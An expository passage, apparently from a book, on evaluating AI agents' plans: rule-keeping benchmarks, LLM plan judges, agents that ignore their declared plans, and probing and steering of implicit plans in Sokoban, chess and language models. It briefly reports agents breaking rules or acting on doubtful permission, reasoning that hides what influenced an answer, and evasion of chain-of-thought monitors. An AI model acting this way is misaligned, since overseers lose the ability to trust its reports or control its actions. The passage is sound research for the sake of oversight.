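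### Counting a success only if the agent kept the rules

Some benchmarks count a run as a success only if the agent reached the goal and broke no rule on the way. Checking the goal alone would give full marks to the softbot that deleted `paper.tex`, while an agent that does nothing would pass a check of the rules alone. Ido Levy and colleagues used the combined measure in *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), which tests agents on office tasks in a web browser. The three agents they tested scored, on average, less than two-thirds as high on this measure as when only the goal counted. Those agents are old by now, but the comparison shows that a goal-only score can count many runs that broke a rule as successes.

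It helps to report both how often an agent reaches the goal and how often it does so without breaking a rule. Suppose one agent reaches the goal in 60 of 100 runs and keeps the rules in 40 of those 60, while another reaches it in only 40 runs but keeps the rules in all of them. Both score 40% on the stricter measure, but the first broke a rule in a third of the runs where it reached the goal. The second is the better choice for a user with irreplaceable files.

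Sometimes no plan can satisfy both the request and the rule. Voria and colleagues describe a benchmark by Yang and colleagues that tests four coding agents on 106 issues from projects with policies on AI contributions, some of which ban them outright. If a user asks an agent to submit a fix to a project with a ban, any plan that gets the agent's fix into the project breaks the rule. The agent should decline and explain why, like the softbot with the broken tape drive, and a fair benchmark has to count that as correct.

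## Language-model agents that write down a plan

The agents in the last case broke rules that other people had set. An agent can also depart from a plan that it wrote itself a minute earlier. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that a program's averaging function gives wrong answers when a list has missing values. Before touching the code, the agent writes this plan:

1. Find the function that computes the average.
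2. Write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Change the function.
4. Run that test again, along with some new ones.

It then opens three files, edits the function and submits the change without writing or running a test.

A typical agent's design does not prevent this. The language model produces each action from all the text it is given, and the plan is only a small part of that text. Late in a long repair, thousands of lines of code and error messages may come after the plan.

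A judge can ask whether the plan was good, whether the agent followed it, and whether it guided the agent's actions. Here the plan was good, but the agent didn't follow it. Another agent might carry out all four steps only because it repairs every bug that way, with or without a plan.

### Judging the plan by itself

VAL could check a block-stacking plan because it had a complete description of the task. Most software repairs have no such description, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan and action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built several such judges. One scores *plan quality* (how well the plan suits the goal), and another scores *plan adherence* (how closely the agent's actions follow the plan). Others look for faults such as badly chosen tools, unsupported claims and wasted steps.

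The plan-quality judge first looks for a section labelled as a plan. If there is none, it can take the plan from the agent's written thinking or a to-do list. If it finds no plan there either, it must say so. It must not fill gaps in the plan using the agent's later actions.

Next, the judge compares the plan with the request and with the tools the agent had at the time. A plan loses marks if it relies on a tool that doesn't exist, overlooks a better tool, or looks up something the agent already knew. The score runs from 0, for a plan that can't feasibly reach the goal, to 3, for one in which every step is necessary and feasible. The repair plan above would probably score well, although the judge might mark it down for naming no tools, which is one of the sample faults in its instructions.

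The instructions forbid any mention of execution when the judge assesses the initial plan. This is a sensible precaution against outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey found in people who knew how a medical decision had turned out. But the record the judge reads can still include the execution, and a judge that has just read about a failed repair may score the plan lower without mentioning the failure. Cutting the record off where the plan ends would be a stronger safeguard. That wouldn't work for a revised plan, because the judge has to know what went wrong to tell whether the revision deals with it.

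### How far to trust the judges

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on records of a research agent answering questions that required web searches and reading files. Human experts had already marked the agent's errors. The half of the records kept for testing contained 281 errors. The specialised judges together found 267 of them, while a single general-purpose judge found 154, even with a description of how the agent worked. Using several judges also means that each record is read several times, so some of this gain may come from the extra reading and not from dividing up the topics.

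These totals cover every kind of error, and few of the errors were in the plans. The table compares the two judges that deal with plans. The second and third rows follow from the precision and recall that Jia and colleagues report.

| | Plan quality | Plan adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors of this kind | 14 | 65 |
| Errors the judge found | 10 | 58 |
| Flags counted as false alarms | 17 | 53 |
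| Same score as a person, on a three-level scale | 69.5% | 86.4% |
| Consistency between runs (α) | 0.628 | 0.827 |

By this count, nearly two-thirds of the plan-quality judge's flags were false alarms. Jia and colleagues think the true rate is lower, because the experts missed some errors that the judges found.

The last row measures whether a judge gives the same record the same score when it runs again. Krippendorff's α compares the disagreement observed between runs, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

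$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Plan quality had the lowest value of the six scores tested on these records. The highest, 0.934, was for a score that penalises wasted steps, which are probably easier to identify than a poor strategy.

Software that automatically rewrites a judge's instructions reduced both weaknesses. One program raised the share of plan-quality errors found from 52.4% to 76.2%, though there were only 14 such errors, so the increase was from about seven to about eleven. Another program wrote more detailed scoring rules, which raised consistency (α) from 0.628 to 0.814. Higher consistency doesn't make the scores more accurate, though, since a judge can repeat the same mistake on every run.

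Seven of the paper's eight authors list an affiliation with Snowflake, which sells data-analysis agents, so independent tests would be valuable. The plan scores also come from just one kind of agent. Jia and colleagues didn't use the plan judges on records from a coding agent or from Snowflake's own product, because neither set contained a visible plan.

### Measuring whether the agent followed the plan

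Counting steps is an alternative to asking a model for an opinion. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix real bugs, using four language models and eight variations of the instructions. The standard instructions contained much the same four-step plan as the example: navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The agent received this plan in its prompt instead of writing it, which limits what the study can show about agents that write their own.

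A program labelled each action with the step it belonged to. From these labels, Liu and colleagues calculated three scores:

- **Coverage** is the share of planned steps that the agent took at least once.
- **Order** is the largest number of planned steps that the agent first took in the right order, divided by the number of steps in the plan.
- **Fidelity** is the number of steps in the plan, divided by that number plus the number of other kinds of step the agent took.

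The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together. With N, R, P and V for the four steps, and E for running the project's existing tests, five possible runs score as follows:

| What the agent did | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, R, P, V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R, N, P, V | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| N, P, V | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| N, P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
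| N, R, P, V, E | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

Repeating a step doesn't lower the score, so an agent can patch again after a failed test. The agent at the start of this section navigated and patched, so it scores 0.63. Liu and colleagues describe a similar real run in which the agent's patch didn't fix the bug.

The scores depend on which kinds of action an agent took, not on how well it performed them, so an agent that edited the wrong function and wrote a useless test could still score 1. In the last row, running the existing tests lowers the score because it isn't in the plan, even though it is good practice and two of the four models often did it without being instructed to.

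In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own plans. Each plan then stayed in the prompt while the agent worked one action at a time. A program counted the plan's structure as kept only if it could match every checkable step, in order, to the agent's actions. Extra actions between the matched ones didn't affect the result.

| Type of task | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
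|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Web navigation (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The agents kept to longer plans less often, partly because longer plans have more steps at which an agent can depart from them. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39.2% of its plans with four or five steps, about what an independent 81% chance of carrying out each step would predict. The same chance would predict about 15% for nine-step plans, and the reported figure for plans of eight to ten steps was 10%. The number of steps alone doesn't explain the steeper decline on the household tasks. Qwen kept to 36.5% of its plans with four or five steps but only 9.5% of those with six or seven, where a constant chance per step would predict about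 23%.

The percentages are uncertain. Oota and colleagues had two people assess 100 of the household runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the program agreed with them at 0.31 and 0.34, and they agreed with each other at only 0.35. People can disagree about which actions complete a general plan step such as "search the kitchen". The small differences between models in the first row therefore mean little.

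### Making the agent follow its plan

An obvious remedy for agents that often drift from their plans is a control program that makes them carry out each step. Oota and colleagues built one for each of four kinds of plan. The table gives the share of household tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed.

| How the agent worked | Success |
|---|---|
| No written plan | 0.440 |
| Its own plan in the prompt, not enforced | 0.480 |
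| A fixed plan, enforced without revision | 0.556 |
| A plan enforced one step at a time and revised along the way | 0.633 |
| Whichever of the four kinds of plan the model chose, enforced | 0.721 |
| A plan divided into subgoals, enforced | 0.840 |
| Several plans, each carried out separately, with a judge choosing the best result | 0.918 |

Success rose from 0.480 to 0.918, but enforcement doesn't explain the whole increase, because the agent in the last row also made about three separate attempts at each task. To test the effect of extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the ordinary agent without a plan three times and had the same judge choose among the results. The method in the last row still did better, by 0.117 to 0.381 depending on the model, so extra attempts don't explain the whole increase either. The fixed plan probably isolates the effect of enforcement best, and it raised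 success by only 0.076.

The benefit also depends on the task. On software repair, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 38.4% of bugs without a plan, 36.0% with its own plan in the prompt and 44.2% with the best enforced method. On Mind2Web, its success rate was 5.8% without a plan, 3.8% with an unenforced plan and 5.7% with the best enforced method.

An agent doesn't always need to finish an enforced plan. With plans divided into subgoals, DeepSeek-V4 completed 84% of the household tasks but carried out every step of its plan in only 37%, so it succeeded in at least 47% of tasks without finishing its plan. These plans averaged 13 steps, some of which were evidently unnecessary.

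### Does a good plan predict a good result?

In Oota and colleagues' study, a plan's score barely predicted whether the agent would complete a household task. A language model scored the plans on a scale based on one by Jia and colleagues. The strongest correlation between score and success, for any of the methods and models reported, was 0.181, so the scores accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

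Plan quality may still matter. DeepSeek-V4's average plan scores ranged only from 2.53 to 2.84 out of 3, depending on the method. If nearly all the plans are decent, or the judge can't tell them apart, the scores will predict little, even if a very bad plan would probably make the agent fail. How an agent carries out its plan matters too. DeepSeek-V4's unenforced plans and its step-by-step plans both scored 2.84 on average, but it completed about 48% of tasks with the unenforced plans and 64% with the step-by-step ones.

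A better test is to change the plan and see whether the result changes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Planning Benchmark* with three models on 400 tasks from two other benchmarks. Each model wrote a plan, then revised it once after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran the agent with the original plan and again with the revised one. In one set of tasks, revision raised the share of GPT-4o's plans judged correct from 61.5% to 84.5%, and the similarity score between its actions and the reference rose from 79.2 to 83.3. Similarity scores for the three models rose by 3.4 to 5.5 points. In the other set, the average reward rose by 0.03 to 0.07 from around 0.6.

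Large improvements in the plans produced only small improvements in the results. The researchers told the critic not to leak hidden information about the tasks. If it leaked some anyway, part of the gain came from hints about the answer rather than better planning.

Liu and colleagues removed either the step that reproduces the bug or the step that validates the patch, and concluded that an incomplete plan was worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini fixed far fewer bugs when its plan left out validation, because it submitted bad patches that a test would have caught. With no plan, the model often ran tests anyway.

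The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote its commands in the wrong format on 349 of 497 bugs, which ended many runs. Adding a harmless final step, a summary of the changes, caused the same problem on 413 bugs. The new wording seems to have disrupted the model's use of its tools, so we can learn little from these results about the quality of either plan.

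A plan's quality also depends on which agent will carry it out. When a plan included the standard step of writing a test before changing the code, some models wrote a faulty test and then spent the rest of the run trying to make their patch pass it. The same models fixed some of the same bugs when they had no plan and skipped the test. A judge who scores the plan against good engineering practice will miss this problem unless they also know what the agent can do.

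A plan can be wrong before the agent starts to carry it out. Sun and colleagues' benchmark tests only planning, in 4,209 cases. The researchers tested 12 models, the newest from late 2025. GPT-5 wrote a correct complete plan in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 19.5%. When the researchers added irrelevant tools to the list of available tools, GPT-5's rate on a matched set of cases fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. The extra tools had much less effect when a model only had to choose the next action.

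Some of the cases were impossible, like the unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. GPT-5 declined 80% of those with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 16% of those that lacked a necessary tool. In the rest, it would have given the user a plan that nobody could carry out. This is a good reason to check plans in advance, even though a high score predicts little.

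None of these studies tests whether a well-written plan predicts that an agent will follow the rules. The softbot's plan could have read "find large files, free some space, check the disk", which sounds fine but doesn't mention deleting the only copy of `paper.tex`. A judge who approved that plan would still have to watch what the softbot did.

### When leaving the plan is right

Skipping a step is sometimes careless. Liu and colleagues found that for two of the four models they tested, runs that fixed the bug had followed the plan significantly more closely than runs that failed to fix it. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was too small to be reliable.

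With GPT-5 mini, the failed runs had followed the plan slightly more closely than the successful ones, although this difference could also be chance. The model tended to skip the reproduction step when the bug report made the location of the fault clear, and to follow the whole plan on harder bugs, which it was less likely to fix. Testing whether following the plan caused the failures would therefore require comparing runs on bugs of similar difficulty, not just the overall averages.

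Bratman's account of when to reconsider a plan applies here. Suppose the coding agent opens the averaging function and sees that the code uses `count` instead of `count_valid`. It would now learn little from writing a test to reproduce the bug, so it can reasonably go straight to the patch. But it still has reason to validate the patch, which could break another part of the program. Skipping either step would lower the agent's adherence score, but only skipping validation would be a fault.

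A judge needs to know what the agent had learned when it departed from its plan. Agent GPA partly accounts for this. If the agent writes a revised plan, the adherence judge compares later actions with the revision, and the plan-quality judge assesses whether the revision is a sensible response to what happened. An agent that makes the same change without recording it may lose marks for adherence. That seems reasonable if the agent works with other people, who may be relying on the original plan, but the lower score doesn't mean the change was wrong.

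The reverse mistake is to keep to a plan that no longer makes sense. The plan-quality judge's instructions include a sample fault in which an agent failed to carry out two steps and then produced an "updated" plan identical to the old one. The agent's later actions might match that plan perfectly even though the plan itself is faulty.

### Did the plan guide the actions?

Even perfect adherence doesn't show that the plan made a difference. When Liu and colleagues ran the same agents without a plan, one model, Devstral-small, still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order, presumably because it had learned this routine in training. A high adherence score for this model is therefore weak evidence that it is using the plan in its prompt.

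Evaluators can test whether a written plan affects what an agent does by varying the plan and comparing the agent's actions. Suppose an agent writes a test in 80 of 100 runs when its plan includes one, and in 75 of 100 when the plan leaves it out. The plan then accounts for at most a small part of the testing. If the second figure were 20, the plan would account for most of it. A single run isn't enough, because the same agent may act differently the next time even with the same plan.

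The plans in Liu and colleagues' study influenced some of the agents' actions but not others. The two DeepSeek models reproduced bugs and validated patches much less often without a plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that step, so omitting the step seems to have made them less likely to do it. But when the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway.

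Plans may also influence agents in ways that adherence scores don't measure. All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with none, and the benefit was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which followed the plan least. Repeating the plan every five steps improved every model's results, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept the agents from exploring irrelevant parts of the project.

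A plan's effect on an agent's actions is harder to test when the agent wrote the plan than when it was given one, because whatever led the model to write "run the test" may also lead it to run the test later. The plan and the action would then match even if the text had no effect. To check whether the text matters, a researcher could let the agent write its plan, change one step before the agent reads it back, and see whether the actions change accordingly.

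### Does written reasoning show why the agent acted?

Many agents also write out their reasoning before each action, but this reasoning may not show why an agent left its plan. In question-answering experiments reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations gave other reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

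Models trained to reason at length can also leave out of their written reasoning something that changed their answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025) added hints to questions and picked out the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

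Whether written reasoning affects a model's answer is a separate question from whether it leaves something out. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Tamera Lanham and colleagues, 2023) tested for an effect by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. This often changed the final answer on some tasks and rarely did on others, so how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer depends on the task.

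The connection may be stronger in long repairs. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning to solve a difficult problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues argue that reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. On this view, the coding agent's notes on which line causes the wrong average are better evidence than its later explanation of why it skipped the tests, because it needed the notes to find the line but could have skipped the tests for any reason.

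Reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. A judge can give weight to a fault that appears in the reasoning, but can't infer that there was no fault because none appears. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its supposed permission was probably automated, and this counted against it. If it hadn't written that, a judge still couldn't have inferred that it believed a person had given permission.

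If an agent's actions stay the same whatever its written plan and reasoning contain, something else must be producing those actions. Researchers have to look for it in the network's internal activity, as they have done with a smaller network that plays Sokoban and writes nothing down.

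## A Sokoban network that states no plan

In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The worker can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so some wrong pushes are impossible to undo. In this small level, X is a wall, W is the worker, B is a box and T is a target:

```
      a b c d
    X X X X X X
  3 X . . . T X
  2 X W B . . X
  1 X . . X X X
    X X X X X X
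```

Suppose the worker pushes the box right twice, to d2, intending to push it up to the target. The worker would have to stand on d1, which is a wall, so the box is stuck in a corner and the level is lost. The worker should instead walk round to b1, push the box up to b3, walk to a3 and push it right twice. Both routes would take three pushes, and both look like a path from the box to the target.

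The coding agent in the last case wrote down a plan, though it may not have followed it. A neural network that plays Sokoban outputs one move at a time and no text, so anyone judging its plan first has to establish that it has one and find out what it is.

### A network trained by reward alone

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained such a network on levels with four boxes. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a little for every step. Training made well-rewarded moves more likely. The researchers call the method "model-free" because they gave the network no worked solutions, no search procedure and no model for predicting the effects of moves.

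The network stores a set of numbers for each square of the board. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. The stored numbers carry over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation it has started. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

Guez and colleagues then tested the trained network on harder levels, showing it the same board for up to ten turns before its moves took effect. It solved about 5% more levels with this extra time. A fixed rule for choosing a move from the board would gain nothing from seeing the same board again, but a search for a solution could get further.

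This is suggestive but not conclusive, because each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring squares. The extra ticks might help only by letting information about a distant wall spread across the board. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by what an agent can do, such as making good use of extra time, rather than by how it works inside. That definition is enough for comparing agents, but judging a particular plan requires knowing its steps.

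### Reading a direction from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for those steps in a network of the same design. They used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a network's internal numbers. Here a probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, $g$, and calculates a score for each possible label $k$:

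$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Training a probe means finding weights $w_k$ that predict the right labels, while the network stays unchanged. For example, suppose $g$ had only two numbers, $(2, 1)$, and the weights were $(3, -1)$ for "up" and $(1, 2)$ for "right". The scores would be 5 and 4, so the probe would predict "up".

Bush and colleagues trained probes for two kinds of label:

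- **Box pushes:** the direction in which the worker will next push a box off this square.
- **Worker moves:** the direction from which the worker will next step onto this square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or never. In the small level, the box-push labels for the good route are "up" at b2, "right" at b3 and c3, and "never" everywhere else. The researchers took the correct labels from what the network later did. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games from other levels.

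Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each label and averaged the five. F1 combines precision $P$ (how many of the probe's predictions of a label are right) and recall $R$ (how many true cases of that label it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For comparison, they trained probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's numbers. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each label for the network's middle layer.

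| What the probe reads | Worker moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the network | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Nine neighbouring squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Nine neighbouring squares of the network | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A probe that reads only one square can't solve the puzzle on its own, so the information about where the box will go must already be in the numbers the network stores for that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

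In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar information in a network they trained themselves. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance.

### How the decoded plan changes

The arrows change as the network computes. In Bush and colleagues' examples, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet, and several routes grow at the same time. In one level, the arrows first show a route for a box down a short corridor. Pushing the box that way would block the corridor and cut the worker off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, two boxes start with routes to the same target, and one route later changes to a different target.

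These examples were chosen to show particular kinds of change, so we can't infer from them how often each kind occurs. A more systematic test used levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor and a box next to it. Pushing the box straight onto that target blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at the far end. If the network works backwards from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer, and it did. It needed no extra turns to solve at least half the levels with the shortest of four corridor lengths, and one, two and three extra turns for the successively longer ones.

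The network doesn't always revise a route when a better one appears. In five examples, Bush and colleagues removed a wall during the game to open a shorter route. The network switched routes in three and kept the old one in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. Like Rosie with her replacement tube, it may then miss an improvement, although nothing shows that it takes the effort of searching into account.

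Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network sometimes gains thinking time by walking the worker in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When these loops began, the decoded plans were worse than at comparable moments in other games, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%, and they improved faster during the loops. Making the network wait for six turns at the start of a game removed about three-quarters of the early loops. If the plan is unfinished and the next push can't be undone, a few extra steps may lose much less reward than a trapped box, but an observer who saw only the worker's path would probably call the loop wasted effort.

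Plans develop over time, so a judge's assessment can depend on when the judge reads them. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares recurrent Sokoban agents, which carry information from one move to the next. A four-layer network had more complete plans at first, but a two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. A judge who read both plans only at the start would underrate the smaller network.

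### Changing the plan inside the network

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the decoded plan affects what the network does, Bush and colleagues changed it. They added a probe's weights for a label to the numbers at a square, which makes the network represent that label more strongly:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same place, 200 for the worker and 200 for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added "never" to squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, added the direction that leads along it. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

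| Layer changed | Worker's route: probe weights | Worker's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid it. Their results also varied a lot between sets. The probe weights still did better in every comparison, and their advantage for boxes in the third layer is hard to explain unless the network uses what the probe found.

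These were simple levels made for the purpose. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction at a box's current square and got the push they wanted in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. The changes seemed to fail when the new push would obviously have trapped the box. For the worker's own moves, the corresponding figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

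The two studies test slightly different things. Changing the direction at the box's current square mostly tests control over the next push. Bush and colleagues also changed squares that the worker or box would have reached later, so their results are better evidence that a whole route guides the network.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism. Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel stores one number per square. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold parts of routes. They call these 59 path channels. For example, a high value at b2 in an "up" channel means that the network will push a box up from b2.

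The network builds a route in roughly this way:

1. It marks possible moves next to boxes, targets and the worker.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The connections for going straight on are stronger than those for turning.
3. It puts negative values where a move is impossible, such as at a wall. These spread back along the route and erase it.
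4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To test whether the path channels matter, the researchers erased the information those channels carried over from the previous move. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced it by 41.3%, so their greater number doesn't fully explain the difference.

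They tested the fourth step on a level with two equally good routes for a box. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

In 2024, the same group had tentatively concluded that the network did not compare several plans and choose the one with the highest value, after looking for a stored value for each plan and not finding one. The later work shows that routes do compete, but in a cruder way than by comparing their total lengths. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Although training penalised every step, the path channels don't record how long a route is. A judge therefore can't assume that the winning route is the shortest, and has to count the steps.

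The detailed analysis covers one trained network. The researchers found the main parts of the same mechanism in four other networks with the same design, which makes it less likely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run.

### Checking a decoded plan against the puzzle

Once the arrows are on the board, a judge can check them much as VAL checks a block-stacking plan. Sokoban's rules are simple and complete, so the difficulty is in reading the plan and not in modelling the task. For each push, the checker needs to know three things:

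- Is the box on the expected square?
- Is the next square in the direction of the push free?
- Can the worker walk to the square behind the box?

At the end, every box must be on a different target.

Suppose the probe shows "right" at b2 and c2 and "up" at d2 in the small level. The arrows connect the box to the target, and the first two pushes are possible, but the third fails because the worker can't stand on d1. If it instead shows "up" at b2 and "right" at b3 and c3, all three pushes are possible and the box ends on d3, so that plan is valid.

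Most levels are harder to check because the arrows don't show the order of the pushes. With four boxes, there are 24 possible orders even if the worker finishes one box before starting the next, and many more if it switches between them. One order may work while another blocks a corridor, so the checker should reject the arrows only if no order works. Even if one does, the network may still push the boxes in a different order.

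The labels also leave out some later steps. Each square has only one box-push label, which covers the next box to leave it. If a second box will cross the same square in a different direction, the labels omit its push until the first box has gone. The path channels contain more of these later steps, because some of them hold moves for the distant future and pass them to other channels when the time comes.

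### When the probe may be wrong

If the decoded plan for the small level fails the check, the network may be about to trap the box. It may also be evaluating a bad route that it will drop a few ticks later, or it may already have the right route and the probe has decoded it incorrectly. Only the first would be a fault in the plan that the network acts on.

The probe makes enough errors that one missing arrow is only weak evidence of a missing step. In the middle layer, it gave the right direction for about 92% of the squares that the worker would later push a box off. If errors were independent, it would get every direction right on a ten-push route only $0.92^{10}$, or 43%, of the time. This is a rough estimate, because real errors probably cluster.

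The 92% figure also doesn't separate the probe's misreadings from the network's changes of plan, because the correct labels come from what the network eventually did. If the network planned to push right and later changed its mind, a probe that read the first plan correctly is marked wrong. Bush and colleagues suspect that many apparent mistakes are steps toward the final plan, since later moves almost always fix them.

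A judge can narrow down the explanations by reading the plan again after a few ticks, comparing the layers, or reading the path channels directly. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the earlier probes gave some weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Changing the path channels directly redirected the worker's moves in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probe. The improvement for boxes was smaller, from 82.5% to 86.3%.

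Checking matters most just before a push that can't be undone. In the small level, the worker can still recover after pushing the box to c2 by walking round and pushing it back. The next push to the right loses the level. If the arrows still show that push when the worker is about to make it, the judge has good reason to stop the network, even if a bad arrow two moves earlier gave little reason to.

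A plan that passes the check is stronger evidence than one that fails, because random misreadings could easily break a good route but would rarely turn a bad set of arrows into a complete solution, especially when the probe reads only one square at a time. The network could still abandon that solution later.

### Three tests for an implicit plan

The Sokoban studies suggest three tests for whether a system has an implicit plan:

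- **Decoding:** can an observer read future steps from the system's internal activity?
- **Intervention:** does changing those steps inside the system change what it later does?
- **Revision:** does the system compare alternatives and change the plan when it finds a problem?

Decoding alone is weak evidence. Sokoban has no chance events, so a fixed policy and the current board may determine every later move. A powerful enough probe could then predict a long sequence of moves even if the system never represented more than the next one. Using simple probes and comparing them with probes that read the board reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

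Intervention is better evidence, provided the researcher changes the representation of a later step. Changing what a system detects now will alter the behaviour of almost any system, even one that doesn't plan, such as a thermostat. But if changing only the representation of a push due ten moves from now changes the push the system eventually makes, the system was probably using a plan.

A system that passes these two tests has a plan, even if the plan is a fixed routine learned in training. If the system also passes the third test by revising its plan, that is evidence that it works out its plans for itself. The Sokoban network passes all three, although it compares routes crudely.

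*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves without running a search program. In positions where the network finds a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interventions showed that activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. So the network passes the decoding and intervention tests in those positions. The researchers selected puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position.

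The evidence on revision is less clear. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly between positions. Considering several lines doesn't show that the network rejects one because of a problem in it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether the look-ahead itself fails on puzzles that the network gets wrong. According to its subtitle, learned priors can override the look-ahead. If so, a judge could decode a sound line of play and still see the network make a bad move, as with a language model that ignores its written plan.

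*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model already represents candidate words for the end of it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of one word and strengthened that of another at that point, the model ended the line differently. These results pass the decoding and intervention tests for the last word.

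But one word is more like a goal for the line than a course of several actions. The plan would be the words that lead up to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if the same representation helps to cause both the planned word and something earlier that prepares for it. For example, some models already represent "accountant" when they choose "an" instead of "a", and removing that representation changes their choice. The study finds that when writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

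Other models show why decoding and intervention must be separate tests. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui decoded the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three model families they tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), but only Gemma-3-27B used that information to produce the rhyme. A judge who used only a probe would have credited the other models with a plan that had no effect at that point.

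*What's the plan?*, another 2026 study, seems to conflict with this result, because it found that interventions could change the rhyme in many models. Different methods may explain the disagreement. Ma and Rui copied internal activity from one run of a model into another, while the other study steered the models by adding to their activity. A large enough addition might change a rhyme even in a model that doesn't normally choose it so early.

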